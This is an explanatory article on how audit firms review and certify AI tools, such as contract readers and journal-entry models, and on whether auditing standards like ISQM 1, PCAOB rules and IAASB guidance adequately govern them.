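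The first check can reveal a serious failure. If a client sells custom-built machines under long contracts with performance bonuses, and the tool selects only three of 900 contracts, the auditor should ask why. But if 60 of the 900 are higher risk and the tool misses six, an auditor who expected "about 60" would probably not be troubled by 54. Testing those 54 might show that some should not have been selected, but it could reveal the missing six only indirectly, for example if a tested contract referred to an amendment in one of them.

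This light review may be justified because the firm also relies on its central tests and other work on revenue. The firm can lower the risk score at which the tool selects a contract, so that auditors test more contracts. An audit team could also read a random sample of the unselected contracts, though the FRC's example does not require this.

### Errors left after review

The share of outputs still wrong after review is

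error rate × (1 − share of errors that the review catches)

If 5 per cent of a tool's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, 1 per cent of outputs remain wrong. Errors that read like correct answers may be harder to spot. If they lower the share of errors caught to 40 per cent, 3 per cent of outputs remain wrong.

The same two detection rates could apply to two ways of reviewing 1,000 contracts. Suppose checking a contract's cited clauses takes five minutes and reading it in full takes 30 minutes.

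| Review | Time | Errors caught | Contracts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0% | 50 |
| Check the cited clauses | 83 hours | 40% | 30 |
| Read every contract in full | 500 hours | 80% | 10 |

Checking citations finds 20 errors, or about one every four hours. Reading everything finds another 20 but takes 417 more hours, or about 21 hours for each extra error. If the firm's staff used to read every contract, reading everything saves no time. A firm cannot claim both the time saved by checking only citations and the accuracy of reading everything.

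A team can spend more of its time on the contracts where errors matter most. Reading the 100 largest contracts in full and checking citations in the other 900 would take 125 hours. If errors are equally common in both groups, the team would still miss errors in about one of the 100 largest contracts, compared with three if it only checked citations.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct output. In the last row, if they wrongly change 2 per cent of the 950 contracts that the tool read correctly, they add 19 errors to the 10 they missed. A more accurate tool can even leave more errors if reviewers become less careful. If the tool's error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, but reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors instead of 80, the share of contracts with uncaught errors rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent.

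Firms have a financial reason to choose the quicker review. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026) reports that UK accountancy bodies issued a draft ethics statement in June 2026 identifying reliance on AI to cut costs at the expense of quality as a threat to professional principles.

### When the tool and the reviewer make the same mistake

The formula works only if the detection rate is the rate for the errors the tool makes. Those errors probably cluster in contracts that people also find difficult.

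Suppose 100 of the 1,000 contracts are hard to read because they are poor scans or use unusual wording. The tool misreads 40 of these and ten of the other 900. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors in ordinary contracts but only 40 per cent in hard ones, so they miss 25 of the 50 errors, 24 of them in hard contracts. A firm that tested its reviewers by spreading errors evenly over all the contracts would have measured a detection rate of 85 per cent and expected them to miss about eight.

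The tool's answer can also influence how much of a contract the reviewer reads. Suppose the tool reports that customers may return only defective goods, and cites clause 9. The reviewer reads clause 9, agrees and stops. Without the tool, the reviewer might have read on to clause 22, which lets distributors return unsold stock.

### Do auditors trust AI too much or too little?

Several experiments with auditors have found too little trust. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how auditors respond to specialists who use AI. A University of Illinois article, *Study* (Moone, 2026), describes the participants as highly experienced auditors recruited with the help of several major firms in the Netherlands.

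The auditors had to judge a discount rate, which converts future cash flows into a present value. The client's management had proposed an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist pointed this out, as one of the researchers explains in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026). The specialist reached the same conclusion in every version, but relied more heavily on AI in some. Before judging the rate, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest, which often included digital skills. The second experiment added a group who wrote about their commute.

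Auditors who had written about their weakest skills were more likely to discount the AI-supported advice severely, and those who had written about their strongest skills were less likely to. Moone reports strong effects but gives no figures. The researchers conclude that auditors who feel inadequate about AI become defensive. They suggest that firms call AI training "skill building" instead of "upskilling" and help staff recognise their existing strengths.

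The advice in these experiments was good, so relying on it more was an improvement. The experiments do not show whether the more confident auditors would also have rejected bad advice. The writing exercise also came immediately before the task, so its effect might not last through an audit.

An older experiment, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted the client's estimate, from either an AI system or a human specialist. According to Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, auditors relied less on the evidence when it came from the AI system. Ulla and Commerford, in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, found that auditors could be more willing to take advice from an algorithm if it learns. If so, the ability to learn may increase auditors' trust in a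 tool even though it makes the tool harder to certify.

The best recent evidence that people trust AI too much comes from outside auditing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions that they believed came from AI if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

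In another experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the US military academy and members of the public responded to advice. The cadets followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent and rejected correct advice at a rate of 45.1 per cent. For the public, the rates were 3.9 and 44.4 per cent. These figures cannot be applied to auditors, who do different work and must document their reasons, but they show that a firm can't assume its reviewers will err only by trusting a tool too much.

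Effort may explain why the results differ. Accepting the suggestion was less work in the labelling experiment, but ignoring the advice may have been easier in the auditing experiments, because accepting it meant challenging the client's management. The researchers do not offer this explanation, and their own account of defensiveness may be right. If effort does matter, though, auditors might accept a report of "no right to return" from the contract reader yet dismiss a valid warning from the journal model. A firm should therefore measure how its reviewers respond to both.

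### False references at Deloitte Australia

A professional firm can also miss errors that are easy to check. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote an A$440,000 report for the Australian government's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about a computer system that automated penalties for people on welfare. This was consulting work, not an audit.

*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes errors that included three non-existent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, which the news site Region identifies as Amato v Commonwealth, from 2019. Deloitte dated the original report 4 July and its replacement 26 September, according to a correction note quoted by Willison (2025). The replacement omitted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and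 agreed to a partial refund.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, drew attention to the errors in Deloitte's report (Newsday, 2025). He found them by checking the citations, according to Business Now's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*. Any checks Deloitte and the department carried out before publication had missed them. These errors were false statements, which are easier to find than omissions because a reviewer can look up each source. If the report had left out an important judgment, checking its references would not have revealed the omission.

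Deloitte said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings. Even if that is true, it would not be an adequate defence in an audit, because an auditor has to document the evidence behind a conclusion and a nonexistent source provides none.

One case is not enough to tell how often such failures happen. In a McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, only 27 per cent of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its content before use.

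### Comparing whole procedures

Human auditors also miss clauses, and two of them may read the same contract differently. They don't always use advice well either. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites research in which auditors relied too heavily on human valuation specialists, and other research in which they ignored them. A firm should therefore compare the whole procedure, including the tool and its review, with the procedure it would replace, rather than with an auditor who never makes mistakes.

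Suppose 20 of a client's 4,000 contracts contain a right to return that the client ignored when it recorded revenue. A team that reviews 40 randomly chosen contracts without error has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A tool that reads all 4,000 and flags 90 per cent of the problem contracts would find 18. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those, about 14 remain. The AI-assisted procedure is much better here despite errors by both the tool and the reviewers.

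The result could be different if the team already chose its sample well. For example, if 15 of the 20 contracts were with large distributors, an experienced auditor might look there first. The FRC also points out that AI output on every item in a population may be less conclusive than traditional detailed testing of a sample. It accepts this as long as the firm's methodology does not overstate what the AI output shows and the overall approach meets auditing standards.

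A fair test would run both procedures on the same contracts and have specialists establish the right answers separately. Evidence about complete audits is less precise. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5.0 per cent reduction in the likelihood of a restatement (a correction to published accounts). This is encouraging, but the investment was in an earlier generation of AI, and the result cannot show whether a particular tool, with a particular kind of review, works better than the old procedure.

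### How to improve the review

Reviewers can do some of the work themselves before they see the tool's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they had to make a decision before seeing its recommendation. The FRC likewise suggests that an auditor might form an independent view, such as a list of the client's risks, and compare it with the tool's.

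One purpose of the board-minutes tool is to help auditors concentrate on the most relevant passages, but an auditor who reads the summary first may overlook what it left out. Reading the minutes first avoids the summary's influence but loses its guidance. As a compromise, a team could read the minutes of the two most important meetings before opening the summary. For contracts, it could read a random sample and the largest few in full before looking at the output.

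Firms can measure detection rates by altering some of the tool's correct outputs on old contracts and counting how many of these planted errors the reviewers find. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a deleted right to return, and some should be in difficult contracts. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 per cent. For a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, that would leave between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent of outputs wrong after review. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so the true rate could be lower. Planting errors in live work would be more realistic, but the firm would have to remove every one before anyone relied on the output.

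Software also encourages auditors to accept its outputs if accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written paragraph. For important terms, a firm could require a short reason for either choice. Explanations can increase overreliance, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is a good reason to show the exact clause beside each extracted term.

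Some errors are hard to catch without specialist knowledge. An auditor may confirm that the contract reader has quoted a bonus clause correctly but fail to see how the clause affects the timing of revenue. An expert in revenue accounting is more likely to notice the effect, but only if the tool has included the clause or the expert reads the contract. Because specialists' time is scarce, firms could reserve it for large contracts, unusual terms and the kinds of error that certification revealed.

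Firms also have to train future reviewers. Auditors develop much of their judgement by doing junior work, which tools may now take over. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed experiments to test whether using generative AI on one task reduces auditors' motivation and the quality of their judgement on the next, but their proposal contains no results. Firms can have junior auditors read some contracts in full before they see the tool's output, which would give them practice and provide the independent readings that the review needs.

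## Whether the existing standards are enough

Suppose an audit regulator's inspector finds that a firm certified a machine-learning tool for reading contracts after it misread four of 60 test contracts. The firm recorded why it considered this error rate acceptable. Paragraph 32(f) of ISQM 1 requires a firm's technology to be appropriate, so the inspector has to decide whether this tool was appropriate.

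There are two views on whether ISQM 1 gives inspectors a sufficient basis for their work. One is that the standard sets objectives and leaves the methods to firms, so a firm can replace code review with error-rate testing without waiting for a new rule. The other is that its objectives are broad and explained only by voluntary guidance, so the requirements for testing, tolerances and monitoring are too open to argument for regulators to enforce consistently.

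### Who holds each view

The IAASB, which wrote ISQM 1, leans towards the view that the standard's objectives are enough. It began its work on AI tools in June 2025 with the working hypothesis that the existing principles, with some extra support from the board, could be a robust foundation for managing the new risks.

There is a good argument that the existing standards are enough. ISQM 1 makes a firm identify what could stop it from meeting each objective and design a response. Variation in the contract reader's answers between runs is one such risk, and repeated testing is a possible response. The standard doesn't need a paragraph on language models for this to work. A detailed rule could also become outdated quickly. If the board had required firms in 2023 to set the temperature to zero, they could not now comply when using the many commercial models that reject that setting.

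American firms seem to agree. Svetlana Gadzhieva's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, from CalCPA, reports that audit firms largely believe existing standards do not prevent them from adopting AI, though the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this.

The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which oversees the IAASB and certifies that its standards have followed due process, comes closest to the opposite view. In its April 2026 list of concerns, the PIOB (2026) points out that non-authoritative material is unenforceable and that the IAASB can publish it without public consultation or certification. It wants oversight to ensure that such material does not take the place of a standard where one is needed. But it also welcomes the IAASB's planned guides as a response to an urgent demand.

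Others have asked only for more clarity. The ICAEW welcomed the FRC's 2025 guidance as a first step but said auditors needed more. In May 2024, a technology working group advising the PCAOB asked it to issue guidance and field-test tools such as AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). None of these statements calls for a separate auditing standard on AI. The dispute is therefore about which questions voluntary guidance can settle and which need a requirement.

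### The IAASB's roundtables and guides

The IAASB's eight roundtables in 2025 had 243 participants, including auditors, regulators, investors and academics. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), the standards "remain resilient", but participants wanted help applying them to tools that are opaque, adapt over time or give different outputs for the same input. The summary does not list the lack of a known answer to check outputs against, although without one a firm will struggle to measure an error rate.

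The board was asking about its own standards, and audit firms have reason to prefer rules that leave the methods to them, so the finding is only moderate evidence that the standards are sound. Participants also asked that regulators interpret the standards more consistently, which suggests that regulators do not yet agree on what the standards require.

In December 2025 the IAASB chose to develop non-authoritative guidance, arguing that it would be quicker to produce than a standard and easier to update and scale down for small firms. To give the guides more weight than ordinary staff publications, the full board has to approve them, and 17 outside experts advise on their content. Seven of the experts come from large accounting networks. Others work for the FRC, the PCAOB and Canada's audit regulator. Their participation does not commit their employers to anything, but it should make inspectors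 in those countries more likely to read the guides as the board intended.

The board published an introduction and Guide 1 on 11 November 2026. Guide 1 covers what counts as an AI-enabled tool, the stages of its life cycle, how responsibility divides between the firm and the engagement team, and what to consider when assessing risks. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* gives provisional dates for the rest:

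- Guide 2, on what firms should do before they deploy a tool, in January or February 2027;
- Guide 3, on using and overseeing tools during an audit, in April or May 2027;
- Guide 4, on monitoring tools and fixing problems after deployment, in July or August 2027, as part of an edition that combines all four.

For a client with a 31 December 2026 year end, the guide on certification will probably appear in the middle of the audit, and the guide on monitoring will probably appear after most such audits have finished. The board may also revise Guide 1 as it writes the others. None of the guides adds a requirement to ISQM 1 or ISA 220.

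### Cases a regulator would have to judge

Existing rules work well when a firm has left something out. Suppose a team uses the journal model but does not document how the firm calibrated it, what data it used or how the team dealt with false alarms. CalCPA reports that American inspectors have found such omissions in journal-entry testing, and that they count as deficiencies even if the tool's output was right. The inspectors needed no special rule on AI, because the general standard on audit evidence was enough. Gadzhieva does not say how many firms were involved.

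The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), a list of technology problems that might call for guidance or changes to standards, describes similar findings by regulators. They found that auditors did not consistently consider whether the input data were relevant and reliable, whether the procedure operated as designed, or whether the output served its purpose. An inspector can identify these failures without deciding how accurate a tool should be.

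The contract reader that made four errors in 60 is harder to judge. Using the same method as for the earlier samples, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 15 per cent. The inspector may think this far too high for a tool whose classifications nobody routinely checks. The firm may reply that its other work on revenue would catch any material error. Paragraph 32(f) does not settle what error rate is acceptable, so the inspector would find it difficult to overturn a generous conclusion in a well-written record. An inspector in another country could decide differently on the same record.

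Defenders of the standard could point out that ISA 530 does not state how many invoices an auditor must test either, yet inspectors regularly criticise samples as too small. The comparison is only partly fair, because auditors and inspectors share statistical tables and long experience of sampling. Firms also write sample sizes into their methods, so an inspector can hold a team to its own firm's rules. Most firms have no comparable history of setting tolerances for language models.

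One remedy would be a short requirement for firms to set and record a tolerance before testing a tool, as auditors already do before they test a client's controls. It would apply equally to a depreciation script and an agent, and it would not become obsolete as models improve because it would not specify a number. A firm could still choose a lax limit, but an inspector could challenge the recorded figure.

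A dispute over whether auditors can ignore a tool's results is the best evidence that guidance alone may not be enough. Suppose the journal model flags 10,089 entries, and the team decides that following them up would take too long and tests a random sample of the ledger instead. The IAASB has published notes answering frequently asked questions about exceptions that a tool identifies. Some regulators objected that two of the notes seemed to let auditors ignore such exceptions and use other procedures instead. They said that auditors cannot "unsee" what a tool has shown them. The guidance therefore led to a new disagreement, which the IAASB has since taken up in its project to revise the standards on evidence.

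In another example from the catalogue, the board published answers on how to document the use of automated tools, but auditors still ask whether they must keep the input data and every intermediate setting, or only the final setting. Questions about technology in analytical procedures have also persisted and, according to the catalogue, need to be clarified through standard-setting. The new guides may do better, since regulators are helping to develop them and they will be longer and more practical. Still, the board's record gives some support to the PIOB's concern.

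ISQM 1 also requires a firm to maintain its technology and monitor its system of quality management, but it sets no interval for retesting a tool. Suppose a supplier replaces the contract reader's language model in February, and the firm reviews its tools every September. An inspector would have a strong case if the firm had no means of learning about the change. If the firm knew but waited two months to run its regression tests, the inspector would have to argue that two months was too long. A fixed interval would not help much, because the right delay depends on how many teams are using the tool and how far their audits have progressed. A requirement to assess a known change before using the tool again would be easier to enforce, though it could halt work at a busy time.

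### Revising the standards on evidence

The IAASB treats the approval of tools as a matter for guidance under ISQM 1 and ISA 220, but it is revising the standards that govern evidence obtained with those tools. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) notes that the August 2026 proposals for ISA 330, ISA 500 (audit evidence) and ISA 520 (analytical procedures) would redefine audit evidence for a digital environment and put more emphasis on the intended purpose of each procedure.

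A clearer purpose could help with a problem auditors have raised about categories. A team might run the journal model to help decide where the risks are or to test the entries themselves, and different requirements apply to each use. If the team has to decide why it is running the model before it sees the flags, it can't later choose whichever category involves less work.

The project has also explored when using technology may be appropriate or even required, and how to prevent overreliance on it. But the standards are unlikely to set an error rate for contract-reading tools. IAASB chair Tom Seidenstein described the proposals as part of a "principles-based, risk-based audit framework", according to Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*. The new standards also won't take effect soon, since firms normally get time to prepare after the board issues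 them.

The current explanatory text of ISA 330, which is under revision, relies on the "inherent consistency of IT processing" to explain why an auditor may not need to test an automated control more extensively. That is reasonable for a three-way match in ordinary software. If a client's language model matches the invoices instead, the control may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions. The final standard needs to limit this reasoning to controls that are repeatable and stable. Otherwise, an auditor could cite it to justify testing an AI control as lightly as a conventional one.

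### American rules

The PCAOB has already added some requirements for technology to two of its binding standards, and these apply in full to audits of 2026 accounts. Under AS 1105, auditors must evaluate the relevance and reliability of information they obtain or process with technology-based tools. Under AS 2301, if they use technology-assisted analysis in a test of details, they must investigate the items it identifies and determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls.

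In the case of the 10,089 flags, AS 2301 gives an American inspector a firmer basis for objecting than the international guidance does, provided that the team was using the model for a test of details. But a team that expects to be required to investigate thousands of false alarms may decide not to run the model, and a random sample would be less likely to find the improper entries. CalCPA reports a similar warning from a PCAOB board member that AI-assisted work could become more expensive to defend than manual sampling if inspectors demand that firms "turn over every rock" in documenting a model.

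The amendments cover technology-assisted analysis in general but do not specifically address AI or how a firm should govern its AI tools. Certification therefore falls under the quality control rules, which are changing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the PCAOB's new standard, QC 1000, in September 2024. It was due to take effect on 15 December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it by a year. In the meantime, firms could remain under interim standards that the PCAOB adopted from the accounting profession in 2003, long before auditors used language models.

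In September 2026 the PCAOB amended QC 1000 to "reduce compliance costs while maintaining the investor protection benefits" (Deloitte, *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November and kept the effective date of 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026).

QC 1000 requires firms to design quality control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB every year. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the PCAOB's chair also plans to focus inspections more on these systems and less on individual audit files. This could matter more for AI tools than any new wording in the standards, because an inspector who examines the firm's system can ask for the contract reader's test results, tolerance and list of model versions, while a single file shows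 only how one team used it. But fewer file inspections would give the PCAOB fewer chances to discover that a tool with good central records performs badly on real clients.

The PCAOB is also setting up a process for firms to consult its chief auditor's office on new AI questions. A firm could use it to get an answer before relying on a tool. Other firms would benefit only if the PCAOB published the answers.

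### Which documents bind firms

A firm can breach a standard, but it can't breach guidance. The table separates the main documents on this basis.

| Document | Binding on | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1, and ISQM (UK) 1 in the UK | Firms in countries that have adopted it | Appropriate technology, with no separate test for AI |
| ISA 220, ISA 330 and ISA 500 | Auditors in countries that have adopted them | Supervision, responses to risk, and evidence |
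| AS 1105 and AS 2301 | Auditors of companies listed in the United States | Reliability of information, and follow-up of items that a tool identifies |
| QC 1000 | Firms that audit those companies, from 15 December 2026 | The firm's quality control system and annual reporting on it |
| FRC guidance of 2025 and 2026 | Nobody | Worked examples, documentation, testing and recertification |
| IAASB guides | Nobody | How to apply ISQM 1 and ISA 220 to AI tools |

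American accountants who audit private companies also have new voluntary material, a practice aid that the American Institute of CPAs issued in October (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The aid separately covers AI that clients use in their financial reporting and AI that auditors use. It also discusses how the difference between AI and standard automation may affect an auditor's risk assessment.

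Guidance can still have considerable influence in practice, because the FRC writes it, inspects the largest audits in the UK and enforces ISQM (UK) 1. A firm is free to certify an agent in some other way, but it may have to convince the FRC that its method was appropriate. Even a firm that follows the guidance cannot be sure that it has complied with the standard, since the guidance leaves the tolerance to the firm's judgement.

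The application material in ISQM 1 does not impose requirements by itself, but it is part of the standard, and the people responsible for a firm's system must understand it. The IAASB could test its advice in the guides first and later move the parts that work into the application material. That move would involve public consultation, which the PIOB says the guides lack, and inspectors could then refer to the text when interpreting "appropriate".

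The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), in which national regulators share their experience, published a report on technology and audit quality in 2026. IFIAR (2026) cautions that the report is based on information shared with the forum and is not a comprehensive assessment of firms' tools or their effectiveness. The report therefore cannot establish whether firms that comply with ISQM 1 have tools that work.

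### A stricter approach in medicine manufacturing

Drug regulators have considered a much firmer rule. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft covered trained models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It proposed allowing only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It also said companies should not use generative AI or large language models in these applications.

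If an audit regulator copied this draft and treated audit evidence as critical, the journal model would qualify because its parameters are frozen. The draft excluded language models as a class, so neither the contract reader nor an agent built on a language model would qualify, even though batch-invariant software could make the contract reader's output repeatable.

A rule of this kind is easy to enforce, because an inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a model is static and deterministic, whereas deciding whether it is "appropriate" may take months of argument. But the rule suits a factory better than an audit. A camera system that checks tablets sees the same product on the same line every day, and a laboratory can establish whether a tablet is faulty. Audit clients differ, so a static model that works for a retailer may fail for a bank. The rule would also get audit's priorities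 wrong, because it would favour a journal-testing model that gives repeatable results but misses fraud over a contract-reading model whose results vary but which finds nearly every right to return.

Other parts of the draft would transfer more easily. It called for companies to set acceptance criteria before testing, and for a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To apply the second requirement, an audit firm would have to measure how many rights to return its staff miss when they read contracts themselves, which few firms are likely to know. This would be expensive, but it would give firms and inspectors a better benchmark than perfection.

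The draft also called for test data to be independent of training data, with controls on who could see the test data. An audit firm that rents a language model therefore has a reason to test it on confidential contracts, if the clients' terms permit this, because those contracts are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

### What bank regulators ask for

Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. It divided validation into three parts: evaluating whether a model's design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what happened. It also called for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by informed, objective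 people who can find a model's weaknesses and have the influence to get them fixed.

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline explicitly covers AI and machine learning and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and match the depth of review and monitoring to that rating.

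Audit firms could easily adopt independent challenge. The people who sign off an audit tool may have helped design it, so a firm could give another specialist access to the tool and the authority to block its release. A small firm with no spare specialist could share the cost of validation with other firms that buy the same product, as long as the tests covered the kinds of client each firm audits.

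Risk ratings can also be extended to machine-learning tools. Most of the six firms that the FRC reviewed did not distinguish between tools by risk. Under a rating system like Canada's, a depreciation script could get a short review, which would give specialists more time for an agent that works on revenue. The rating should depend on how a firm uses the tool as well as on the technology. A contract reader that only suggests questions for a meeting needs less testing than one that decides which contracts nobody will read.

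Auditors can only partly adopt the practice of comparing outputs with outcomes, because they may never learn about a missed fraud. The contract reader's outputs can be checked with some effort, since a specialist can usually tell whether a contract includes a right to return by reading it. A regulator could therefore reasonably require firms to reread a random sample of contracts each year and report the error rate.

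Improper journal entries are so rare that checking a random sample would not reveal how many the model misses. A rule copied from banking would mainly make firms count false alarms, and a firm could lower that count by raising the model's threshold for flagging entries, which would also make it miss more fraud. A regulator would learn more about this model from tests that plant improper entries in the data and count how many it flags.
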